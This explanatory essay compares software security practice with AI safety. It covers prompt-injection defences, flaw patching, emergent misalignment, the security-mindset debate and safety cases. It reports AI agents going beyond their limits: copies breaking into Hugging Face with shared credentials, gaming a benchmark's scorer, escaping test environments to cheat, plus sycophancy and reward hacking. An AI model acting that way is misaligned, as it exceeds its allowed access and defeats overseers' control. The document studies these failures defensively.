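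Models often have good reason to follow instructions they find in data, so a perfect boundary would cause problems of its own. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page that says "Please log in first". An agent (a model that can act through tools such as email or a browser) can't complete the purchase if it ignores this. The same words may be trustworthy in an official part of a page and suspicious in a customer review. In tests with no attack, three commercial models completed between 52% and 60% of their tasks. When Li and colleagues added a filter that looks for injected instructions, the models completed under 2%. Language models thus lack both of the support factors that make parameterised queries work.

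### Moving the boundary outside the model

David C recommends putting the main safeguards in conventional code that limits what the system can do. He quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends you an email can't delete your files, so a model that has just read the email shouldn't be able to either. Narisetty and colleagues trace such designs to Biba's model, a classic computer security scheme in which a program that has read untrusted data may no longer authorise sensitive actions. In August 2026, the NCSC similarly urged developers to use sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for agents, according to Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

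The rule is safe but restrictive, since an assistant that loses its tools whenever it reads an email can't do much with email. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a less drastic design called CaMeL. Later papers describe how it works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss:

1. A first model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, formats the entries and emails the result to the boss.
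2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When a step involves understanding untrusted text, such as calendar entries that other people wrote, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools. It stores this model's answer under a name, and the first model never sees the contents.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to each stored value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
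5. Before any action, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy written in code. The policy might, for instance, allow a new calendar event only if every person invited is someone the user trusts.

This closely resembles a parameterised query. The program fixes the sequence of operations before any untrusted text arrives, and the text can only supply values for those operations. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry could alter the wording of the email, but it couldn't make the assistant delete files, because the program contains no such step.

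CaMeL takes an approach that *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) divides into six patterns. In all six, once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it limits the model | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
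| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before reading any data | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads the text, and a model with tools handles the answer without seeing it | Change the hidden answer |
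| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading any data, as in CaMeL | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the search made from the request |

For the recruiter, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest map-reduce. A separate model reads each CV and fills in a form with entries such as years of experience and highest degree. Ordinary code then ranks the forms. Hidden text in one CV can't reach the model that reads the next, so a candidate can't get a rival rejected.

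But the candidate in David C's example wanted to be approved, and this design doesn't fully prevent that. Hidden text could still persuade the model to enter 20 years of experience instead of two. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that an applicant could get the same result by sending an especially good-looking CV. The form also gives the recruiter a specific claim to check. The redesign protects the system's actions much better than it protects the model's judgement of the text it reads.

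In the system Shkolnikov (2026) describes in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, a fixed program chooses every external action from trusted inputs alone. He can prove that injected text has no influence on that choice, but he can only measure how well the model's answers resist injection. In one test, his defences raised the share of attacks resisted from 27% to 94% and lowered answer quality by about 4%.

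### What the redesign costs

In its first tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as paying bills and answering email, compared with 84% for an undefended system. No attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens, so it would cost considerably more to run. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested designs like this mostly against fixed sets of attacks, against which many defences inside the model also did well until attackers adapted.

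The results for usefulness also depended on the choice of tasks. An assistant asked to pay a particular bill can plan every step in advance, but one asked to fix a faulty program can't know which files it will need until it has looked at some. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks that all do, and repeated the test with four models. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed none of the tasks.

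Neither benchmark shows what completion rate a company should expect, because that depends on how many of its own tasks require replanning. If CaMeL failed all six such tasks in AgentDojo, it must have completed about 82% of the others. A company in which 30% of tasks require replanning could then expect it to complete roughly 57% of all its tasks. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different models and the newer tasks are longer. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so a system that could ask a person for help when its plan failed might do better.

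Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that general-purpose agents must be able to revise their plans, since even a missing software package can make the original plan useless. But if an agent revises its plan because of something it has read, untrusted text can influence its actions again. They would let a model judge whether a revision is malicious, but show it only a short, structured description of the change instead of the raw text, and leave ambiguous cases to people. Such a judge is harder to manipulate than one that reads everything, but it is still a model, so the guarantee becomes weaker.

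Some designs already make this kind of compromise. DRIFT, for example, starts with a fixed plan and uses a model to approve changes. In Li and colleagues' tests with three commercial models, it completed 27% to 34% of tasks under attack, while 1% to 3% of attacks succeeded. Without a defence, the same models completed about 56% of tasks, and 12% to 38% of attacks succeeded. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed 53% of tasks, but 9% of attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues consider it the more practical option, which may be right for an assistant that recommends restaurants. But 9% is far too high for an assistant that can transfer money, especially since the researchers describe the attacks in their benchmark as relatively weak.

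These designs also rely on someone labelling the sources of text correctly. Most of them trust whatever the user enters. If a user pastes in a paragraph from a malicious website, the system will treat it as the user's own instruction, and the interpreter will carry out the wrong plan.

### Verdict

The remedy for SQL injection can't be applied within the language model itself, because it relies on a component that enforces the difference between instructions and data. Nobody knows how to build such a component into a model that learns how to treat both from its training. Training the model to tell them apart and marking which text is data make attacks less likely to succeed, but developers have to measure by how much.

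Setting the commands before the data arrive also works for AI assistants once the system is redesigned. It works best when the assistant can plan its task in advance and code can check each potentially harmful action. For open-ended work, such as much of programming, the designs with the strongest guarantees currently prevent the assistant from doing its job.

Parameterised queries work unchanged in the conventional software around a model. If a model reads a complaint and supplies a surname for a database search, a stranger may have chosen the text, so the program should pass it as a parameter, just as it would if a customer had typed it. If the model writes the whole query, there is no fixed command for a parameter to protect, so developers have to limit what the model's database account is allowed to do.

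## Finding flaws, disclosing them and patching them

Parameterised queries rule out a class of flaws in advance. Most other flaws stay in a program until somebody finds them, and engineers remove them one at a time. Suppose a customer complains that the refund program rejected her request on day 30. An engineer reproduces the failure by entering the same dates, locates the faulty comparison, corrects it, reruns the tests and releases a new version. A flaw that an attacker could exploit is called a vulnerability. Whoever finds one usually tells the company privately, and the company discloses it to the public when it releases the fix, or patch.

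It is not obvious that finding, disclosing and patching flaws makes software safer, because disclosure also tells attackers about the flaws and many users are slow to install patches.

### Whether patching makes software safer

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, turned this doubt into a simple model in 2004. Let *C*_pub be the damage attackers do once a flaw is public, and *C*_priv the extra damage they do if they find it first and exploit it in secret. Disclosing the flaw costs *C*_pub for certain. Keeping quiet costs *C*_pub + *C*_priv, but only if an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which has probability *p*_r. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected damage only if

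p_r (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would add a quarter to the damage, *p*_r has to be above 80%.

Different people are likely to find the same flaw only if the software has few flaws. In that case, reports should become rarer as patches remove them. Rescorla looked for such a decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which each had between 39 and 111 recorded vulnerabilities, and found no clear trend in any of them. He concluded that the evidence for a benefit from finding flaws was weak, and suggested shifting some of that effort to recovering from attacks.

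Two years later, *Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, reached a more favourable conclusion with better data. Rescorla's database did not reliably record when a flaw had entered the code, so Ozment and Schechter worked this out from the source code's history. They studied 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. Of these, 87 were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant but slow decline. It took more than two and a half years for half of the old flaws to be reported. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a faster decline from less data.

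The study can't rule out that people searched less, because nobody recorded their effort. OpenBSD is also a favourable case. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later followed OpenBSD for 22 years and the web browser Firefox for nine. The number of known flaws per line of code fell in both, although new code was not reliably safer than older code. Recent versions look better than they are, since people have had less time to find their flaws. Still, the evidence now favours Ozment and Schechter. Patching seems to make a program slowly safer, as long as most of its code stays the same. In OpenBSD, at least 61% of the lines in the last version were unchanged since the first.

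Faster patching would also strengthen the case for disclosure. If it cut *C*_pub to 40% of *C*_priv, disclosure would be worthwhile whenever *p*_r was above 29%. Automatic updates speed up patching, but they can spread a faulty update just as quickly.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

The file that CrowdStrike sent to its customers on 19 July 2024 was such an update. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong. The rules in the file could refer to 21 input values, but the program that read them supplied only 20. Earlier files and the automated tests had used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the program never had to look for the missing value. The new file required a comparison with that value, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

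CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the file had reached 8.5 million machines, under 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but people had to restart many of the others by hand.

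CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it did not stage the release of files like this one. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since introduced staged releases for these files, with a rollback if problems appear.

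Because the engineers knew the precise cause, they could repair the fault and also add a check that compares the number of inputs whenever they build the program. They used this check to confirm that no other type of rule had the same mismatch.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

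Rollback worked because it requires only a copy of the old version and control over which version users get, so nobody had to understand the fault first.

The staged release was less successful. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. A staged release can only catch failures that make some monitored signal worse, and flattery, unlike a crash, can improve the ratings that a company uses to judge an update. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' ratings. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to testers' impressions.

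OpenAI's account of the cause is much less exact than CrowdStrike's. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that these changes together may have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. To confirm this, engineers would have to retrain the model with different combinations of the changes, and even four changes would give 16 combinations.

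A company can't roll back a model whose weights it has published, as Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute remarked after the GPT-4o episode. Users of a conventional program can keep an old copy too, but they normally want the patch because the flaw puts them at risk. If a model's flaw is that it helps people build weapons, the people who want that help are the most likely to keep the old copy.

### Changes that do not stay local

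After withdrawing a bad update, developers still have to repair it. They often do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples. An engineer used to conventional software might expect examples about one subject to change the model's behaviour only on that subject.

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that the effects can reach much further. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, they fine-tuned models on answers that contained insecure code. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. So the change depended on both the insecure code and what the examples implied about why the assistant was writing it.

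Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct and incorrect answers, then tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on the correct answers did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on these subjects alone did not cause the effect.

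In later experiments, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, depending on the model and the subject. Such figures depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers in several ways and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which are unusual but harmless, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. They argue that researchers should subtract this kind of general disruption before they attribute misalignment to a specific mechanism.

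Rates of 17% or more are well above that baseline, although the studies used different models and scoring. The baseline is also a problem for anyone who wants to patch a model, because few developers would think to run safety tests after teaching a model about aesthetic preferences.

These experiments do not show that an ordinary repair makes a model malicious, because developers normally train on good answers. But a model can also generalize too broadly from good answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set in which users always give correct answers and the model confirms them. A reviewer would find no mistakes in this set, but a model trained on it counts as sycophantic if it goes on to confirm wrong answers too. Similarly, examples that teach a model to accept customers on day 30 might also make it more willing to accept them on day 31.

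The spread can also help developers. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and trained it further on 200 harmless examples, after which their tests no longer detected any misalignment. Harmless examples worked even when they were unrelated to alignment.

Preventing the problem during training has proved harder. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses two methods that penalise a model for developing the unwanted trait. One stopped working during a second pass through the training data, and the other failed because the model came to represent the trait differently. A stricter method, which removes the relevant directions from the model's internal representation, still worked after a second pass. That is encouraging, but commercial models go through far more training.

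Researchers are also getting better at locating causes. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, and narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening one of them, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is closer to finding a faulty line of code than anything in OpenAI's account of sycophancy. However, the researchers had caused the misalignment themselves and had the original model for comparison, and an engineer investigating a user's complaint may have neither advantage.

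### Beliefs about bugs

Decades of experience with ordinary software have taught people that bugs can do serious harm, but also that engineers can fix them. Several beliefs lie behind this confidence:

- A vulnerability comes from a mistake in the code.
- Someone who reads the code carefully enough can find the mistake.
- A bug stays fixed.
- A program does the same thing every time it runs.
- A team that starts with a specification can build software that meets it.

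Lessons from conventional software about finding and fixing flaws can mislead people about language models. Bad behaviour usually comes from the training data, which is far too large for anyone to read. Retraining may stop a failure on the prompts engineers test but not on others. A small change in wording can produce a different answer, and developers can't fully specify a model's behaviour in advance.

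This list arguably makes ordinary software look easier to fix than it is. At the semiconductor plant that Shaw describes, other teams could discover a bug in the measuring program and adjust their own software to compensate. Correcting the bug would then make their results wrong in the opposite direction. Fixed bugs can also come back, so programmers keep the tests that exposed them.

The objection is fair, but engineers can still predict the effects of a fix to a program much better than those of a change to a model's weights. They can read the changed code and search for other code that relies on it. Shi and colleagues cite research that found security patches are even more localised than other patches. A search of the code would have missed the other teams at the plant, but for a model's weights, nobody even has a list of what relies on what.

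### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Users can still report failures, and some people have proposed AI bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for reports. Khlaaf supports borrowing from security where it fits, but criticises two such borrowings in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*.

Some proposals rank AI harms with methods designed for security vulnerabilities, such as DREAD and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Security protects a system from its surroundings, whereas safety protects people and the environment from the system. CVSS measures a flaw's impact by the damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A chatbot that persuades a patient to stop taking a necessary medicine may leak no data, corrupt no files and stay online throughout, so the impact score could be zero. Khlaaf would assess such a case by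 the severity and likelihood of the harm to people. She adds that the security scores are subjective even for their original purpose.

Khlaaf also objects to the way AI developers use the term "red teaming". In security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI red teams usually just look for harmful answers, so that developers can update the model later. Khlaaf thinks "boundary testing" or "stress testing" would be a better name. The search is useful, but a company that has done only this has not tested whether its staff would notice an attack.

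Unlike a report about the refund program, a report about a model also needs to include how often the same prompt failed, the model version, the system prompt and anything the product had stored about the user. If a failure occurs in 2% of attempts, the rule of three implies that an engineer needs about 150 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing it at least once. Programmers face the same difficulty with intermittent bugs, but in language models intermittent failures are the norm.

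### Verdict

Flaw reporting transfers unchanged from conventional software to advanced AI, provided that companies score reports by harm to people. Reproducing a failure also transfers, though it takes more attempts.

Methods for locating the cause of a flaw do not yet carry over from conventional software to a model's weights. Engineers can sometimes identify a suspicious dataset, reward or internal feature, but they can't reliably trace an arbitrary complaint to its source. Methods for fixing one behaviour without changing others don't carry over either, because they depend on parts that engineers can change separately, which a model's weights lack.

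Retesting after a change also applies to AI models, but it takes more work. Engineers who make a small change to a program can concentrate on the code it affects, but after fine-tuning a model they also have to test behaviour that seems unrelated to the change. Even if they find no problems, the result has the same limits as any other test on a model.

Staged release transfers to advanced AI for failures that show up in the company's monitoring. Rollback transfers unchanged to models that a company runs on its own computers, but not to models whose weights have been published.

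It is unknown whether finding, disclosing and patching flaws makes language models safer over time. Finding out would take a study like Ozment and Schechter's, which followed the same flaws for years in code that mostly stayed the same. But retraining can change every weight in a model, so its successor may lack some of the old flaws and have new ones. Rescorla's doubt may also apply more strongly to language models. If the prompts that make a model misbehave are practically unlimited, fixing them one by one will hardly reduce an attacker's chance of finding another.

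The entire cycle of finding, disclosing and patching flaws applies unchanged to the conventional software around a model. This includes CrowdStrike's lesson that data files need staged releases as much as code does. A system prompt is one such data file, and a company can restore the previous version in minutes.

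## Assuming an intelligent adversary

Patching flaws one at a time works badly against someone who keeps looking for more, so security engineers assume from the start that an intelligent opponent will search for any that remain. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, discuss the protocols that computers use to prove who they are, some of which consist of only two to five messages. Even protocols this short are hard to get right because an opponent can alter the messages at will, and people routinely found bugs in well-known ones years after publication. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in a *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, calls a computer that suffers only random faults "Murphy's computer", in contrast to Satan's.

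### The security mindset

Engineers normally think about how to make things work. Security also requires thinking about how someone could make them fail. Schneier illustrates this in *The Security Mindset* (2008) with a toy ant farm that came with a card instead of ants. The buyer filled in an address, and the company posted the ants there. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to anybody he named.

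In the fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, divides this skill into two parts. The easier part, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking each one. A programmer who fears that someone will steal the file of users' passwords might encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may find a way to make it do so. Hiding seven keys would help little, because someone who can read two of them off the disk can probably read them all.

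The harder part is to stop assuming that nobody can read the password file. The computer can store only a one-way hash of each password, which is easy to calculate from the password but practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Parameterised queries have the same advantage, since they work without anyone having to recognise an attack.

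Yudkowsky would design AI systems in this way too. Suppose developers worry that a system might improve itself dangerously fast overnight. Instead of arguing about how likely that is, they could make the system pause after a set amount of improvement until a person has checked it. If that mechanism works, the speed no longer matters. He would also have the system wait for permission before using a new capability, so that safety doesn't depend on an operator pressing a button in time.

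Neither Schneier nor Yudkowsky offers a controlled comparison of engineers who think this way with engineers who don't, so the evidence that it makes software safer is mostly professional experience. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky guesses that building a new kind of system this way takes at least two years longer or 50% longer, whichever is less. The reason for spending that extra time is much better established, and it is arithmetical.

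### Why unlikely failures do not stay unlikely

Yudkowsky imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10^100 of the about 10^2400 possible inputs. A random input then has about one chance in 10^2300 of being bad. Even at a billion random inputs a second, the program would almost certainly never misbehave before the end of the universe. But someone who understands the program may be able to work out one of the bad inputs directly.

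The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests. If 1,000 such requests arrive at random, about ten get through. An attacker who keeps varying a request until one works succeeds within *n* attempts with probability

1 − 0.99^n

If a filter stops 99% of random requests, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 100 independent attempts and a 95% chance in 300, which is the rule of three from the attacker's side. An attacker who then repeats whatever worked will get through on about 900 of 1,000 total attempts, on average. Anyone who learns the trick can get through every time, although the filter still stops 99% of random requests.

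Re-weighting by the mix of requests from before the filter existed would not correct for this, because blocking some kinds of request makes attackers switch to others. Random faults don't respond this way. If reviewers start checking date comparisons more carefully, programmers won't make more mistakes elsewhere.

### Pope's objection

Alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that computer security is a poor guide to training AI systems to have good values. Most fields aren't like security, and Pope thinks more people would have acquired the security mindset if it were useful for a wide range of problems. Machine learning is strange in its own way. Engineers can often swap components of a neural network without changing what it does, which they could not do with a rocket. Pope compares machine learning to quantum mechanics, where people go wrong if they reason from bouncing balls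 or ordinary waves.

Pope's main argument is that usually nobody is trying to defeat the training. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. But gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, won't change to make a training method less effective. If a method gives AI systems good values 99% of the time, Pope considers it very close to a full solution.

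Pope accepts that users attack models after release, but adds that the models don't attack themselves. ChatGPT didn't steer ordinary conversations towards prompts that would make it break its own rules, and its answers suggested that it would rather not be manipulated. Good values also don't require resisting every possible input. Extreme pain or starvation could make any person act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. Pope's test is whether a person or an AI system tries to avoid such situations.

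Pope agrees that a badly misaligned AI system would be an adversary. But a system that doesn't exist yet can't interfere with the training of the current one, so developers should focus on not creating it. Pope adds that the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children, the one case where people already shape the values of a general intelligence.

### The replies

One commenter answered that security differs from ordinary software engineering because the system is "thinking back", and that AI developers are deliberately building systems that think. Methods that work on today's models might work only because the models don't reason about those methods. Pope replied that the laws governing training don't think back, although a misaligned system produced by training would.

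The commenter agreed, but described training as a search through possible systems for one that scores well on the chosen data and objective. If most choices of data and objective lead to systems with unwanted aims, developers need to look hard for flaws in theirs before training. By this point, the two disagreed mainly about how many choices lead to such systems, and neither had a measurement.

Ben Pace had made a similar case in 2019, in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. He argued that a badly built AI system, unlike a badly built bridge, which simply falls down, might look for weaknesses in its own structure and conceal them until it could use them. Pace distrusted correcting bad behaviour as it appears, an approach the AI researcher Yann LeCun seemed to favour, because developers may not notice a powerful opponent until it is already working against them.

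Pace also doubts that seeing more of what a system does will necessarily make it secure. If prison guards start watching one office block, prisoners who planned to dig a tunnel there can dig it in another.

A reader responded that developers could avoid creating powerful adversaries, for instance by improving systems in small steps and using each one to help design the next. Developers would still need very reliable ways of detecting bad systems, because a single one they missed could become an adversary. Until that happened, no powerful system would be working against their detection methods. The argument assumes that AI improves gradually.

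This reply also points to a weakness in Pope's 99% figure. If each training run independently had a 1% chance of producing a hostile system, 50 runs would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. Developers might therefore need a much lower failure rate even if nobody attacked their method.

### What searches for flaws

The two sides largely agree on the support factor: assuming an adversary is worth the effort when something in the setting searches for flaws. Yudkowsky's dialogue adds that the search matters more than any hostility behind it. Users, the training process and the trained system could each be searching, and whether the assumption is worth the effort may depend on which of them is.

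Users plainly do. Some try to get forbidden answers, and outsiders try prompt injection. They can also tell each other what works.

Training searches for weights that score well, so it can find flaws in the scoring even without an opponent. Suppose a grading program mistakenly gives full marks to certain wrong answers. Out of 1,000 candidate models, ten exploit the mistake and score 100, while the others score between 80 and 95. A developer who picks a model at random would get one of the ten 1% of the time, but a developer who picks the top scorer would always get one. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o may have arisen similarly, through a new reward based on users' ratings.

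Training can also defeat a safeguard that is part of the score, as it did with one of the penalties meant to prevent emergent misalignment. Pope's claim that a good method won't decay is therefore too general. It holds better when a method's flaws don't affect the score, since training doesn't select for them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

When Pope wrote, there was little evidence that trained systems would search for flaws on their own. A later forum comment, *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, objects that computer security credits only failures that someone can demonstrate, and that almost none of the proposed AI failures had been demonstrated outside toy systems. A large example appeared in July 2026.

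That month, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' reasoning.

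OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but they all used the same store of software packages, which wasn't designed to prevent users from communicating. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board.

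Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the proof without breaking into anything. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a proof they had obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not implemented. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

Having many agents helps an attacker in the same way as having many attempts. If each of 1,200 agents has one chance in 1,000 of finding a particular flaw, there is about a 70% chance that at least one finds it, and that agent can tell the others. One agent did find working credentials for Hugging Face and posted them on the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

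No human told the agents to do this, and their instructions made clear that they should use only the specified flaw. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another refused to take part, and a few held back from particular actions, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

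These agents looked for flaws without any malicious user encouraging them, so they don't fit Pope's description of ChatGPT as a model that doesn't seek out its own failures. About 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI hadn't built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, though OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

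### What the incident leaves open about values

The agents don't seem to have been hostile to people. They often tried to get around automated security checks, but they rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. Simply pursuing a high score doesn't explain everything they did, since some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the others. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training some agents to work together might have made them more likely to accept each other's requests, but how training produced the behaviour was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' work, as was whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

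Several explanations therefore remain possible. Training may have rewarded passing by any means, in which case better rewards might largely solve the problem, as Pope would hope. The agents may have had fairly good values that gave way when they faced an impossible task alongside hundreds of cheating peers, as people's values can under extreme pressure. Or training on long, difficult tasks may tend to produce aims that persist against developers' wishes, which would be closer to Yudkowsky's fear. Developers could test these explanations by retraining the model without the suspected rewards and giving it the same impossible tasks.

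The incident doesn't provide a useful failure rate either. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the message board, but many may not have found it.

The investigation had other limits. OpenAI chose the dates covered and could remove non-public information from the report. A reader on LessWrong criticised the company for taking credit for an independent investigation under such restrictive terms. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. These problems make the findings about motives less certain, but they give little reason to doubt that the attack happened.

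It was not the only such incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions Anthropic agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and dozens of other incidents METR has documented across the major AI companies. Nobody has yet established that they share a cause. METR wants companies to record such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by outsiders, to find out what motivated the agents and how training led to those motivations.

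### Verdict

The lesson applies unchanged when the adversaries are users. A company should expect some users to look for rare failures and share what they find, so a low failure rate on ordinary prompts doesn't show that failures will be rare under attack.

In training, the lesson applies to whatever is optimised, including rewards, grading programs and any tests developers use to choose between models. Developers should assume the training process will find mistakes in these. The lesson does not extend to flaws that do not affect the score, because nothing in training searches for them. Developers still need to make such flaws rare, especially if they train many models.

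When the possible adversary is the trained system itself, the lesson applies unchanged to the design of the environment in which capable agents work. OpenAI's agents searched their environment for weaknesses, so isolation has to hold even when agents look for a way around it. It is not known whether training usually gives systems aims that conflict with their developers' wishes. Developers can isolate their agents properly without knowing this, just as a programmer can hash passwords without knowing whether anyone plans to steal them.

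## Arguing from evidence that a system is safe enough to use

Engineers learn about a system from every test, proof, patch and staged attack, but somebody still has to decide whether the results justify using it. In industries such as nuclear power and railways, engineers often write down the reasoning behind that decision as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2026 the leading AI companies were starting to write similar documents about their models.

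### From hazards to a safety case

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe how engineers of critical systems arrive at such an argument. The two were among the first to propose structured safety cases. For an autopilot, the steps are roughly these:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors and how often they fail.
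2. State what the autopilot must achieve there, such as holding its altitude within a certain range.
3. Look for hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to harm, such as a dive that nobody commanded.
4. Write safety requirements, for instance that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard, including any that the safeguards introduce. A fire suppression system, for example, can itself fail.
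6. Specify how the autopilot will work.
7. Build it, and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Argue that all this is enough to justify using it.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has had an accident because of a failure at step 7, although engineers carry it out mainly through code reviews, automated code analysis and tests. They trace the accidents to step 5 and the steps that feed into it. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor led a control program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down. The program worked as designed, but its designers had not dealt with the hazard of that one sensor failing.

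A small safety case for the shop's refund assistant might begin by describing the system, in which a language model talks to customers and a conventional program makes the payments.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Answer to the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop never pays a refund that its rule forbids | A machine-checked proof of the payment program | The model might alter the payment records | The model's database account can only read them |
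| The assistant wrongly turns away fewer than 1% of eligible customers | 300 test conversations without such a mistake | Staff wrote the conversations, and customers write differently | None yet |
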